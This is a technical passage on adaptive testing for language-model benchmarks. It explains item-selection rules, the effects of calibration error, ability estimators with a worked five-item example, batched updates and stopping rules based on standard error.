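Chang and Ying's own proposal measures how well an item separates the current estimate from abilities further away. For a single alternative ability θ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) information of item j is

$$K_j(\theta\,\|\,\hat\theta) = P_j(\hat\theta)\log\frac{P_j(\hat\theta)}{P_j(\theta)} + \left(1-P_j(\hat\theta)\right)\log\frac{1-P_j(\hat\theta)}{1-P_j(\theta)}$$

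This is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two abilities if the estimate is correct. The selection rule adds it up over an interval around the estimate and takes the item with the largest total:

$$KL_j = \int_{\hat\theta-\delta}^{\hat\theta+\delta} K_j(\theta\,\|\,\hat\theta)\,d\theta$$

The half-width δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers so far. Close to the estimate, K is about half the Fisher information times the squared distance from it, so for small δ the integral is about δ³/3 times the Fisher information. The rule therefore gradually becomes maximum-information selection as the test goes on.

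In the five-item bank, with an estimate of 0 and an interval from −1 to 1, B still has slightly more KL information than C (0.16 against 0.15). With an interval from −2 to 2, C has more (1.25 against 1.15), because its answer separates 0 from 2 better than B's does. So KL information does not always lead to a flatter item, though it does in one of Chang and Ying's examples. One item there has a = 2 and a guessing floor of 0.1, the other has a = 1.5 and no floor, and both have difficulties near the estimate. Fisher information is higher for the steeper item. KL information is higher for the flatter one if the interval is wide enough, since the floor makes the steep item poor at ruling out much lower abilities.

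Chang and Ying also tested the rule in simulations, one of which used 254 reading items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement. Each test had 40 items and started from an ability estimate of 0. KL selection reduced bias for examinees at −2 and −1 and made no real difference at 1 and 2. It clearly reduced the mean squared error only at −2. At the other abilities it helped noticeably only early in the test, and after 30 items the two rules were practically equal.

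#### Expected posterior variance

A Bayesian alternative, which goes back to Owen in the 1970s, works out what would happen after each possible answer. For every candidate item, the program computes the variance of the posterior after a right answer and after a wrong one, and weights the two by their predicted probabilities:

$$V_j = \bar P_j\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid\text{right}) + (1-\bar P_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid\text{wrong})$$

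The Bayesian rule then picks the item with the smallest expected posterior variance, V. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compares this rule with maximum information in a different response model, in which ability cannot exceed 1. The typical error was 0.0528 with the Bayesian rule and 0.0569 with maximum information. The Bayesian rule took 23 microseconds per item and maximum information took 12, a negligible difference compared with the time a language model takes to answer.

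A more serious failure occurred in the comparison when the program re-estimated ability by maximum likelihood. The estimates for some strong examinees reached the upper limit of the scale, where the calculated information of every item was zero. Item selection therefore became effectively random for them, and the error among high performers more than doubled. An estimate that also used the prior distribution avoided the problem.

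#### Saving the steep items

Items with high discrimination (*a*) are informative only over a short range of ability, so it can make sense to save them until the ability estimate is good enough to choose ones that are informative near the examinee's true ability. In *a-stratified* selection, the program sorts the bank into layers by discrimination and works from the lowest layer to the highest. Chang and Ying similarly argued that an item with low discrimination may be the better choice when little is known about the examinee.

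Stratification helps only when the ability estimate is quite far off. For two items of equal difficulty with no guessing floor, one with discrimination a = 2 and the other with a = 1, the steeper item is more informative for any model within 1.66 units of that difficulty. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1, most models are that close to the middle at the outset. The case for stratification is stronger in banks with much higher discriminations, because those items are informative over a narrower range of ability.

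Most of these refinements probably matter little for a test like ATLAS, which gives every model at least 30 items. They matter more for tests of 10 or 20 items, and for models at the extremes of the ability scale, furthest from the starting point.

### Items that look better than they are

All of these rules assume that the item parameters are known. *a-Stratified Computerized Adaptive Testing in the Presence of Calibration Error* criticises earlier comparisons of selection rules for treating estimated parameters as true values. Calibration overestimates the discrimination of some items and underestimates that of others, and these two kinds of error affect maximum-information selection differently.

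Suppose calibration puts the discrimination of item A at 1.5 when the true value is 1. Its apparent information at θ = 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.56, so the test picks A instead of B, but A provides less than half that much. If calibration had put the value at 0.5, the apparent information would be 0.06 and the test would not pick A. Selection therefore favors items whose discrimination is overestimated, and the errors do not average out among the items a model answers. Squaring a makes the effect worse. Psychometricians call this *capitalization on chance*, and van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, point out that it affects any method that picks a best subset using estimated values.

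Van der Linden and Glas measured the effect in simulations published in 2000, and Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012) summarize the main results in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*. When a bank contained items calibrated on samples of different sizes, the test most often used items from the smallest samples, especially those with only 250 respondents. Items with below-average discrimination hardly ever appeared. Choosing items by maximum information rather than expected posterior variance made no great difference. With 1,200 items in the bank and 20 in the test, the average error in the ability estimate was larger than with a smaller bank, because a larger bank offers more overestimated items to choose from.

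Olea and colleagues ran simulations with a 3PL model and banks of 197 and 788 items, modeled on a real test of English grammar. With the larger bank, 20-item tests and 500 calibration respondents, more than 90% of the items selected at some abilities had an overestimated discrimination, compared with about half under random selection. The estimated test information was about 30% too high for abilities between −1 and 2, and nearly 40% too high at an ability of 1. With 1,000 respondents, it was between 12% and 24% too high.

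The ability estimates were affected much less. In the middle of the scale, their actual error was about the same whether calibration had used 500 or 1,000 respondents, and adaptive tests remained more accurate than tests with randomly chosen items. The problem was mostly with the standard error. If a test's estimated information is 40% too high, its reported standard error is about 15% too small, and a test that ends at a preset standard error will end too soon.

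Human testing offers several ways to limit the problem:

- *Matching on difficulty.* The test picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate and ignores discrimination. In the simulations by Olea and colleagues this nearly eliminated the overstatement, but it increased the error in ability considerably.
- *The progressive method.* Selection is almost random at first and gives more weight to information as the test goes on. This reduced the share of overestimated items at most abilities by 5% to 10%, with no loss of accuracy.
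- *Two calibrations.* One set of parameter estimates selects the items and an independent set scores the answers, so an error that got an item selected does not carry over into the score.
- *Discounted information.* The program subtracts a margin for calibration error before it ranks the items.

Veldkamp and Verschoor (2019), in *Robust Computerized Adaptive Testing*, worked out a version of the discount:

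$$I_j^R(\theta) = I_j(\theta) - z_j\,SD(I_j(\theta))$$

SD is the standard deviation of the item's information due to calibration error. The multiplier z is largest for the items that appear most informative and close to zero in the middle of the ranking, because overestimated items should collect at the top. To show why a discount might be needed, they described a bank of 100 items that were identical except for small calibration errors. The ten that looked best appeared to carry 20% more information than they really did. In their simulated adaptive tests, however, the correction had less effect than they expected. *The Impact of Parameter Estimation on Computerized Adaptive Testing* reports more success with a Bayesian selection procedure for banks in which many items are variants of a common parent.

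Language-model benchmarks can be more prone to this error than the exams in these studies. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated on 102 models, about a fifth of the smallest sample that Olea and colleagues considered realistic. A 50-item test from HellaSwag uses roughly one item in 200, compared with one in 39 in the most extreme condition of the grammar simulations. The hierarchical priors in their calibration, which pull extreme parameter values toward the average, should reduce the problem but are unlikely to remove it. ATLAS calibrates on thousands of models, so its errors should be smaller, and it has enough models to split between two separate calibrations. Balkır and colleagues avoid this error because all items in their response model share one discrimination.

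### Mislabelled items

Because the rule favors items with high discrimination, it seldom selects those with a wrong answer key, which usually have low discrimination.

Hofmann and colleagues checked this with MMLU-Redux, for which reviewers went through MMLU questions by hand and marked the faulty ones. Across all their models and checkpoints, an adaptive test of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, or about one in every hundred tests, while a random sample of 100 items contained 0.75.

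This result is consistent with discriminations being overestimated. A hundred models may be too few to tell whether an item's discrimination is 1.5 or 2, but enough to identify an item on which strong models do no better than weak ones. The selection rule is therefore good at avoiding bad items but less reliable at ranking good ones. It also screens out only faults that lower discrimination. If the answer to an item has leaked into the training data of the stronger models, the item will look highly discriminating and the rule will tend to select it.

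### Several abilities at once

When the response model gives each language model several abilities, θ becomes a list of numbers, and so does each item's discrimination, α. An item might depend strongly on mathematical ability and only slightly on programming ability. The chance of success is the logistic function of αᵀθ − β, where β sets the item's difficulty, and the information becomes a matrix:

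$$\mathbf I_j = P_j(1-P_j)\,\boldsymbol\alpha_j\boldsymbol\alpha_j^{\top}$$

The diagonal entries of an item's information matrix give the information about each ability separately, and the off-diagonal entries give the joint information about each pair of abilities. Adding these matrices over the items answered so far gives the accumulated information matrix **I**, whose inverse approximates the covariance matrix of the ability estimates.

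To rank the items, a program has to reduce each item's Fisher information matrix to one number. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* that the most obvious choice, the trace (the sum of the diagonal), is not good enough. The variance of the estimates depends on the whole accumulated matrix, and a new item's trace does not reflect the information already gathered from earlier items.

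Suppose a test has accumulated information of 10 about mathematics and 1 about programming. A mathematics item with α = (2, 0) and a programming item with α = (0, 1.5) are both available, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each correctly. The traces are 1.00 and 0.56, so a rule based on the trace picks another mathematics item. The two variances add up to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The mathematics item would reduce this total only to 1.09, while the programming item would reduce it to 0.74.

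*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* uses *D-optimal* selection, which picks the item that maximizes

$$P_j(1-P_j)\,\boldsymbol\alpha_j^{\top}\,\mathbf I^{-1}\boldsymbol\alpha_j$$

This is the proportion by which the item would increase the determinant of the accumulated matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible ability combinations. In the example, the mathematics item scores 0.10 and the programming item 0.56, so D-optimal selection takes the programming item. The accumulated matrix has no inverse at the start of a test, because a single answer gives information about only one combination of abilities. A prior distribution for the abilities can supply a starting matrix. In the study's experiments, this version estimated full pass rates more accurately than a Rasch version at every test length.

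Krumdick and colleagues had a different aim, which was to predict a model's results on benchmarks it had not taken. They use *V-optimal* selection, which reduces the uncertainty of those predictions. Let **C** be the inverse of the accumulated information, and let **M** be the sum of ααᵀ over all the items whose results the test should predict. With w = P(1 − P), the score of a candidate item is

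$$s_j = \frac{w_j\,(\mathbf C\boldsymbol\alpha_j)^{\top}\mathbf M\,(\mathbf C\boldsymbol\alpha_j)}{1+w_j\,\boldsymbol\alpha_j^{\top}\mathbf C\boldsymbol\alpha_j}$$

The score is the amount by which the item's answer would reduce the total variance of the predictions, measured before the logistic function converts them to probabilities. If all the target items in the example are mathematics items, the programming item scores zero and V-optimal selection chooses the mathematics item, even though mathematical ability is already measured better than programming ability. D-optimal selection suits a test that reports a profile of abilities, while V-optimal selection suits one that forecasts particular results, though someone must first choose those results.

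Krumdick and colleagues also divide the score by the average number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) that the item used during calibration. For GPT-4o, an average item from one table-repair task costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions, so the number of items is a poor measure of a test's cost. The same division works for a single ability. If item A took 1,000 tokens and item B took 3,000, A would provide 0.25 units of information per thousand tokens and B 0.16, so the test would start with A.

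### Scores between 0 and 1

In the response model from Balkır and colleagues for fractional scores, ability affects both the expected score μ and the variance kμ(1 − μ), where k = 1/a². The Fisher information therefore has two parts:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k} + \frac{(1-2\mu)^2}{2}$$

The part from the mean equals a²μ(1 − μ), the 2PL formula with μ in place of P. The part from the variance has no counterpart for right-or-wrong items. It arises because the model assigns very little variance to scores near 0 or 1, so even a small deviation is evidence about ability.

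Balkır and colleagues leave out the variance part and justify this with some algebra. Since (1 − 2μ)² = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ), the full formula can be rewritten as

$$I(\theta) = (a^2-2)\,\mu(1-\mu) + \tfrac12$$

If a is greater than √2 (about 1.41), the full formula's value rises with μ(1 − μ), so it ranks items in the same order as the shortened formula. Both then select the item whose expected score is closest to one half. If a is below √2, the order reverses. With a = 1, for example, an item with an expected score of 0.5 has information of 0.25, and one with an expected score of 0.9 has 0.41. The test would then select items whose results are almost certain.

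They reran their experiments with the full formula. Eight of their nine combinations of dataset and scoring method had a discrimination above √2, and for those the test chose the same items and produced the same rankings in every run. The exception was Nemotron-PII, a dataset for finding personal information in documents, with an average discrimination of 1.39. Its agreement with the full ranking (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.67 to 0.38. When they also used the full formula to update the ability estimate, the estimate diverged in 40% of runs.

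The variance part depends entirely on the assumption that scores have variance kμ(1 − μ), which real scores often violate. When Balkır and colleagues compared predicted with observed variances, the fit was moderate for three of the nine combinations and poor or very poor for the other six. The shortened formula still uses the assumed variance as a weight, but it does not use the spread of the scores as evidence about ability, so it is safer even where the longer formula is theoretically more complete.

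## Updating the ability estimate after each answer or round

The ability estimate that guides each choice of item comes from the likelihood, the probability of all the answers so far as a function of ability. Under local independence it has one factor per answered item:

$$L(\theta)=\prod_j P_j(\theta)^{y_j}\,\left(1-P_j(\theta)\right)^{1-y_j}$$

A right answer (y = 1) multiplies the likelihood by P, the modeled probability of a right answer, and a wrong answer (y = 0) multiplies it by 1 − P. The item parameters stay fixed at their calibrated values, so the ability θ is the only unknown.

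Each update uses all the answers so far, so their order doesn't affect the estimate, and an early answer can gain or lose influence as later ones come in. In his early work on tailored tests, Lord explored a simpler method that moved the estimate up after a right answer and down after a wrong one, in steps that shrank as the test went on. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, cite simulations by Wu from 1985 in which re-estimating from the full likelihood was more efficient at moderate test lengths.

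### Maximum likelihood

The most direct estimate is the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. Under the 2PL model, the log-likelihood has a slope of zero at that ability:

$$\sum_j a_j\left(y_j-P_j(\theta)\right)=0$$

Each term is the slope for one answer. If the slopes add up to a positive number, the model has done better than its current estimate predicts, and the estimate should rise.

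Maximum likelihood cannot give a finite ability estimate at the start of every test. While all the answers are right, raising θ always makes them more probable, so the estimate is infinite until the model misses an item. A run of wrong answers gives minus infinity. A test that uses maximum likelihood therefore needs a separate rule for the first items. Chang and Ying's design raises the difficulty after each right answer until the first miss, or lowers it after each wrong answer until the first success, and only then computes an estimate.

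A guessing floor causes further trouble. The equation for the 3PL model has an extra factor:

$$\sum_j a_j\,\frac{P_j^*(\theta)}{P_j(\theta)}\left(y_j-P_j(\theta)\right)=0$$

As before, P\* is the chance of success without the floor. When ability is far below an item's difficulty, P\*/P is close to zero, because a right answer is probably a guess. The left side can now rise and fall as θ changes, so the equation may have several solutions, or none.

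Suppose a model taking the five-item bank misses item B (a = 1.5, b = 0.5) and solves the harder item C (a = 2, b = 1). Without a guessing floor, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is 0.99. With a floor of 0.25 on both items, the estimate is minus infinity, because the likelihood is highest for a model with no ability that guessed C correctly.

Chang and Ying avoid this by replacing the factor P\*/P with a constant, its value when the item's difficulty is ideal for the current estimate. For a floor of 0.25 the constant is 0.85. The left side then falls steadily as θ rises, so the equation has at most one solution. In this example the solution is 0.65.

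### Posterior mode, and the five-item test continued

Most adaptive tests of language models add a prior distribution, which states how probable each ability is before the test. The usual choice is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, up to a constant. The ability at its peak is the posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Since the logarithm of the standard normal density has slope −θ, the 2PL equation becomes

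$$\sum_j a_j\left(y_j-P_j(\theta)\right)-\theta=0$$

The extra term pulls the estimate towards 0, and the pull grows with distance. A finite solution exists even after a single answer. The prior also counts as one unit of information, so the approximate standard error is

$$SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sum_j I_j(\hat\theta)}}$$

The test of the five-item bank began at an ability of 0 and chose item B. Suppose the model solves it. The new estimate is the solution of

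$$1.5\left(1-P_B(\theta)\right)-\theta=0$$

A program can find the estimate with Newton's method, which divides the left side by the total information to get each step. Starting from 0, the left side is 1.02 and the information is 1.49, so the first step leads to 0.68. A second step leads to 0.66, which solves the equation. B's information there is 0.55 and the total is 1.55, so the standard error is 1/√1.55, or 0.80.

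At 0.66, item C has the most information (0.89), well ahead of E (0.39), A (0.22) and D (0.13). The program asks C, and the model misses it. Both answers enter the new equation:

$$1.5\left(1-P_B(\theta)\right)-2P_C(\theta)-\theta=0$$

The new ability estimate is about 0.37. At that value, the right answer to B pushes the estimate up by 0.82, the miss on C pushes it down by 0.45, and the prior pulls it down by 0.37. B's push was 0.66 when it was the only answer. It is larger now because the estimate is lower, and a right answer to B is more surprising from a weaker model. B and C contribute information of 0.56 and 0.69, which together with the prior gives a standard error of 0.67.

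The next item is E, which has information of 0.30, compared with 0.24 for A and 0.16 for D. At an ability of 0.37, the model has only a 16% chance of solving E, so a right answer would change the estimate much more than a miss. A right answer would raise it by 0.46, to 0.83 (standard error 0.58), while a miss would lower it by 0.09, to 0.28 (standard error 0.64).

Hofmann and colleagues use the posterior mode and recompute it after every item.

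### Posterior mean

The posterior mean, or expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate, averages all abilities in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$\hat\theta_{EAP}=\frac{\int\theta\,L(\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int L(\theta)\,g(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Here g is the prior. The integrals have no exact formula under the logistic models, so programs compute them on a grid of abilities. Five points are enough to show the calculation when the model has solved B and missed C. The prior weights in the table are relative to the peak at 0.

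| Ability | Prior weight | Likelihood (B right, C wrong) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| −1 | 0.607 | 0.094 | 0.057 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.340 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.108 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.56. Multiplying each by its ability and adding the results gives 0.17, and 0.17/0.56 is about 0.31. A much finer grid gives the same value to two decimals, but real programs use more points because the posterior narrows as the test goes on. The posterior standard deviation, computed from the same grid, serves as the standard error. On the finer grid it is 0.70.

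Computing the posterior mean requires no iterative search, so it cannot fail to converge or stop at the wrong peak. The mean differs from the mode (0.37) because the posterior has a longer tail towards low abilities. The gap shrinks as answers accumulate and the posterior becomes more symmetrical.

### Weighted likelihood

Maximum-likelihood estimates have a systematic error even when they are finite. They tend to lie too far out, above the true ability for strong models and below it for weak ones. Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, derived an estimator that removes the largest part of this bias without a prior. It adds a correction to the likelihood equation:

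$$\sum_j a_j\left(y_j-P_j(\theta)\right)+\frac{J(\theta)}{2I(\theta)}=0$$

I is the total information of the answered items. Under the 2PL model, J is the slope of I, so the correction pulls the estimate towards the ability where the answered items are most informative. The 3PL model needs a different J. Warm proved that the estimator is less biased than maximum likelihood and has the same variance in long tests.

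Partchev, in *Bias-corrected (Warm's) estimates of ability*, the documentation of a statistical program, notes that the estimates stay finite when all answers are right or all are wrong. After a single right answer under the 2PL model, the equation reduces to P = 3/4, so the estimate is the ability at which the model would solve that item 75% of the time. For item B, that is 1.23. The four estimators give these results in the worked example:

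| Estimator | After B right | After B right and C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 0.65 |
| Posterior mode | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Posterior mean | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Weighted likelihood | 1.23 | 0.73 |

After the second answer, the weighted likelihood estimate is slightly higher than the maximum likelihood estimate because items B and C together are most informative at an ability of about 0.89. The difference of 0.08 is small compared with the standard error of about 0.8. Linacre, in *Warm's Mean Weighted Likelihood Estimates (WLE) of Rasch Measures*, also says the difference is usually less than the standard error. Every finite estimate in the table gives the same next item, C after the first answer and E after the second.

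Li and colleagues use two of these estimators in ATLAS. During the test, they compute the posterior mean after each item because it is stable with few answers and can draw on what is known about the spread of abilities. They found weighted likelihood unsuitable at this stage because it tends to be unstable when the record is extreme, such as all right answers, and extreme records are common early in a test. In the example, a single answer moves the weighted likelihood estimate from 0 to 1.23, which is a large jump even though the estimate stays finite.

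The full-bank reference estimate uses weighted likelihood because the models differ widely in ability, and a prior centred at 0 would pull estimates at both ends of the range toward 0. With hundreds or thousands of answers per model, the instability of early estimates is no longer a concern.

The short test and its reference use different estimators, so some of the reported error could come from the prior rather than the missing items. The prior's effect shrinks as the short test gathers more information. At a standard error of 0.3, the prior would pull an estimate of 2 down by about 0.17, but at 0.1 it would pull it down by only 0.02.

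ATLAS also computes its standard error from the items' information alone, without the prior. In the worked example, the standard error after two answers would then be 0.89 instead of 0.67, but the difference soon becomes negligible in a longer test.

The medical test in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* estimates ability with the posterior mean under a standard normal prior, for both the adaptive test and the full bank. Its simulations used catR, a free package for the statistical language R. The package offers all four estimators, and Magis and Raîche describe it in *Random Generation of Response Patterns under Computerized Adaptive Testing*.

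### How far the prior pulls

A prior centred at 0 moves strong models down and weak models up, an effect known as shrinkage. With a standard normal prior, a good approximation for the posterior mode is

$$\hat\theta_{MAP}\approx\hat\theta_{ML}\cdot\frac{I}{I+1}$$

where I is the information from the answers. Take a model that solves 10 of 20 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2. Its maximum-likelihood estimate is 2. The information is 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the posterior mode is 1.66. A weak model that solves half of 20 items with a difficulty of −2 gets −1.66. The two models are 4 units apart by maximum likelihood and 3.3 units apart after shrinkage. With 100 items instead of 20, the strong model's estimate would be 1.92.

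This shrinkage is reasonable when the tested models resemble the calibration sample, because it reduces random error more than it increases bias. It is a poor choice for a new model that is stronger than nearly all earlier ones, because the prior assigns such a model a very low probability. A wider prior reduces the shrinkage. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate after 20 items would be 1.90.

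Shrinkage changes the ranking only if it affects models unequally. If every test runs until it reaches the same standard error, all estimates shrink by about the same proportion and the order stays the same. In a test of fixed length, the items provide less information about a model whose ability is outside the range the item bank covers, so its estimate shrinks more.

The medical study compared its adaptive test with random samples of the same length, averaging 100 simulated samples per model. The random samples underestimated ability by 0.130 on average, compared with 0.033 for the adaptive test. With random samples, the strongest models fell furthest below their full-bank estimates. OpenAI's o1, which ranked first on the full bank, dropped to third, behind two Gemini models. Most of the random items were too easy for o1 and carried little information, so the prior had more influence on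 its estimate.

The figure for the adaptive test needs caution because the study's results table is hard to reconcile with its method. Qwen2.5-3B solved 62.5% of its 24 adaptive items and has an ability estimate of −0.24, while Qwen2.5-7B solved only 43.5% of its 23 items and has a higher estimate, −0.10. Item difficulties in the bank have a standard deviation of only 0.20, so differences between the selected items can hardly explain the reversal. The adaptive estimates also rank all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank does, even where neighbouring models differ by 0.01 and the standard error is about 0.3. Sorting the two columns of estimates separately, or a similar error, could produce this pattern. If that happened, the correlation of 0.988 between adaptive and full-bank scores is also too high.

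### Updating in rounds

Asking one item at a time is slow when a model reasons at length. In the medical study, DeepSeek-R1 took 54 minutes to answer 59 questions. MiniMax-M1 took 109 minutes to answer 48, which is more than two minutes per question. A program can save time by sending a batch of items in parallel and updating the estimate once all the answers are in. If MiniMax-M1 answered its 48 questions in four rounds of 12, and each answer took the same time, the test would last about nine minutes.

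The ability calculation is the same after a batch of 12 answers as after a single answer, except that the likelihood gains 12 factors at once. Item selection is less adaptive, because the program chooses the whole batch using the estimate from the previous round and cannot use the answers to earlier items in the batch to choose later ones.

The information lost by choosing a batch of items from an old ability estimate depends on how wrong that estimate is. Suppose a program sends ten items with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 because its estimate is 0. If the model's ability is 0, the batch provides 5.6 units of information. If the ability is 0.5, it provides 4.9, a loss of 13%. If the ability is 2, it provides only 1.0. Batches therefore usually lose more information at the start of a test, when the estimate is less accurate, which favours a few small rounds followed by larger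 ones. Spreading the difficulties in the first batch would also limit the loss for very strong and very weak models.

Human examinations have long used a form of this called multistage testing. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) describes a basic version with two stages. Everyone first takes the same module of medium difficulty. Those who score below a cut-off then take an easy module, and the others take a hard one. Larger designs add stages and difficulty levels. Because there are only a few possible paths, examiners can review every version of the test in advance. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, uses multistage tests.

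Fixed modules would also let evaluators check each module for faulty or overlapping items before any language model takes it. It is unclear how much less precise the ability estimates would be. Hofmann's group, Li's group and the medical study all update after every answer, so their results do not show how accuracy changes with batch size.

### Why the choice of items does not spoil the likelihood

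In an adaptive test, the model's earlier answers determine which items it receives next. This seems to conflict with local independence, on which the likelihood depends. In a three-item example from van Rijn and colleagues, everyone starts with item 1, those who miss it get item 2, and those who solve it get item 3. No one can therefore solve both item 1 and item 2, yet the product formula for a fixed test gives that outcome a nonzero probability.

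Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, resolve the paradox by writing the selection step into the probability. In simplified notation, the probability of a record is

$$P(\text{record}\mid\theta)=\prod_t P(\text{item}_t\mid\text{earlier record})\;P(y_t\mid\theta,\text{item}_t)$$

The first factor is the probability that the program selects a particular item, given the items and answers so far. In the miniature example it is always 1 or 0. In ATLAS, which draws at random from the five most informative items, it is 1/5. Given those earlier items and answers, this probability does not depend on θ. It therefore multiplies the likelihood by the same constant at every ability and changes neither the location of the likelihood's peak nor the posterior, so the program can ignore how it chose the items and use the ordinary likelihood.

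In the example, there are four possible records: item 1 wrong and item 2 wrong or right, or item 1 right and item 3 wrong or right. With the selection step included, their probabilities add up to 1, as they should:

$$(1-P_1)(1-P_2)+(1-P_1)P_2+P_1(1-P_3)+P_1P_3=1$$

The argument holds only if the reason an answer is missing can be found in the recorded data. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, examine this condition for adaptive tests, time limits, skipped questions and tests in which examinees choose their own tasks. A language model that runs out of time or tokens presents a similar problem. If this happens mostly on items the model would have gotten wrong, dropping those items makes the model look better than it is. Scoring them as wrong avoids this, but the test then also measures whether the model can finish within the limit.

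Some statistics are less reliable than the likelihood when items are selected adaptively. Van Rijn and colleagues show that a common check of local independence, which compares the observed and predicted frequencies of answers to pairs of items, gives misleading results for multistage data unless it takes the routing into account. Such checks are simpler to run on calibration data in which every model answered every item, as Li and colleagues did.

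### When the estimate converges on the true ability

A valid likelihood does not guarantee that the ability estimate gets closer to the true value as the test gets longer. Textbook proofs that it does usually assume the items are fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive test chooses each item using an estimate that may be wrong. A bad estimate could lead to uninformative items, whose answers would do little to correct it.

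Chang and Ying proved that this does not happen under the Rasch model if the supply of items at every difficulty is unlimited and the test always picks an item whose difficulty equals the current maximum-likelihood estimate. The estimate is then *consistent*, meaning that it converges on the true ability with probability 1. It is also *asymptotically normal*, meaning that in long tests its errors follow a normal distribution, here with variance 4/n after n items. Choosing every item optimally with the ability known in advance would give the same variance. The standard error is 2/√n, or 0.4 after 25 items and 0.2 after 100. If only certain difficulties are available, the estimate still converges, but its variance is the inverse of the information gathered.

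For the 2PL model, the ability estimate has been proved to converge when the test matches item difficulty to the current estimate and keeps every discrimination between two fixed limits. Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, for example, discriminations could fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The total information would then never exceed 0.41, and the standard error would stay above 1.5 however long the test ran.

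Rising discriminations can be just as harmful. In Chang and Ying's counterexample, the nth item has discrimination n³, and the first estimate is well below the true ability. There is some chance that the model misses a long series of items at first and solves every item after that. Each right answer raises the estimate, but the steps shrink so quickly that the estimate stays more than one unit below the true ability. The later items are so steep that they carry almost no information at the true ability, so they cannot correct a large early error in the estimate.

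For the 3PL model, the proof uses the modified equation with constant weights and requires the guessing floors to stay below a fixed bound less than 1. None of these results fully covers the standard rule, which picks the item with the highest information in the bank and so chooses difficulty and discrimination together. The proofs also cover only maximum-likelihood estimates and the modified version, not estimates with a prior, although the influence of a fixed prior disappears as information accumulates.

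A real item bank departs further from the theory because it is finite and its item parameters are estimates. ATLAS has 839 items for ARC and 627 for TruthfulQA, and only some of them are informative for any one model. A longer test does not correct errors in the parameters. If every difficulty is 0.2 too high, the ability estimate converges to a value 0.2 too high. Chang and Ying regard their theory as guidance for choosing a selection rule and say that practitioners still need simulations to evaluate a particular adaptive test.

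## Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An adaptive test needs a stopping rule, or it could go on until it has used the whole bank. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, treats stopping as a separate problem from choosing items. Of the eight adaptive methods it compares in detail, five adapt the choice of items, three adapt the length of the test, and none does both. ATLAS and the medical test adapt both, and they stop when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a threshold.

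### Where the standard error comes from

The standard error follows from the slope of the log-likelihood. Call the slope at the true ability S, and the total information of the answered items I. The slope falls by about I for each unit of ability, and it is zero at the maximum-likelihood estimate. The estimate is therefore about S/I away from the true ability:

$$\hat\theta-\theta\approx\frac{S}{I}$$

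S depends on which answers the model happens to give. Its average is zero, and its variance is I, because Fisher information is the average squared slope and independent answers add up. Dividing S by I divides its variance by I²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{I}{I^2}=\frac{1}{I},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt I}$$

The version that counts the prior comes from the posterior. A normal distribution with variance v has a log-density that curves by 1/v. The log-likelihood curves by I and a standard normal prior by 1, and the two add up in the log-posterior:

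$$SE=\frac{1}{\sqrt{I+1}}$$

A prior with standard deviation s would contribute 1/s² instead of 1.

The first formula, which ATLAS uses, describes how much the estimates would vary if a model of fixed ability took many such tests. The second, which corresponds to the medical test's posterior mean, describes how uncertain one model's ability is, given its answers and the population that the prior represents. Both formulas treat the estimated item parameters as exact and use the information at the estimated ability, not the true one.

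### From precision to test length

To bring the standard error down to a threshold SE, a test must provide 1/SE² of information. Without a guessing floor, an item provides at most a²/4, so the shortest possible test has 4/(a²·SE²) items. The table gives this minimum when every item's difficulty equals the model's ability.

| Standard error | Information needed | Items at a = 1 | Items at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
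| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.316 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 45 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 100 |

If the prior contributes one unit of information, reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes 41 items at a = 1 or 11 at a = 2. Halving the standard error always takes four times the total information. An item with information i lowers the standard error by about ½·i·SE³, so an item with information 0.25 lowers it by about 0.016 when the standard error is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when it is 0.2.

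Real tests are longer than these minimums because they choose their first items using a poor ability estimate and use up the most informative items early. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that simulated tests with the medical bank took 58 items on average to reach a standard error of 0.316, and 149 to reach 0.224. The stricter threshold needs about twice the information but took 2.6 times as many items.

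### Reliability

Test developers often choose the threshold by way of *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If abilities have variance σ² and estimates add an independent error with variance 1/I, then

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1/I}$$

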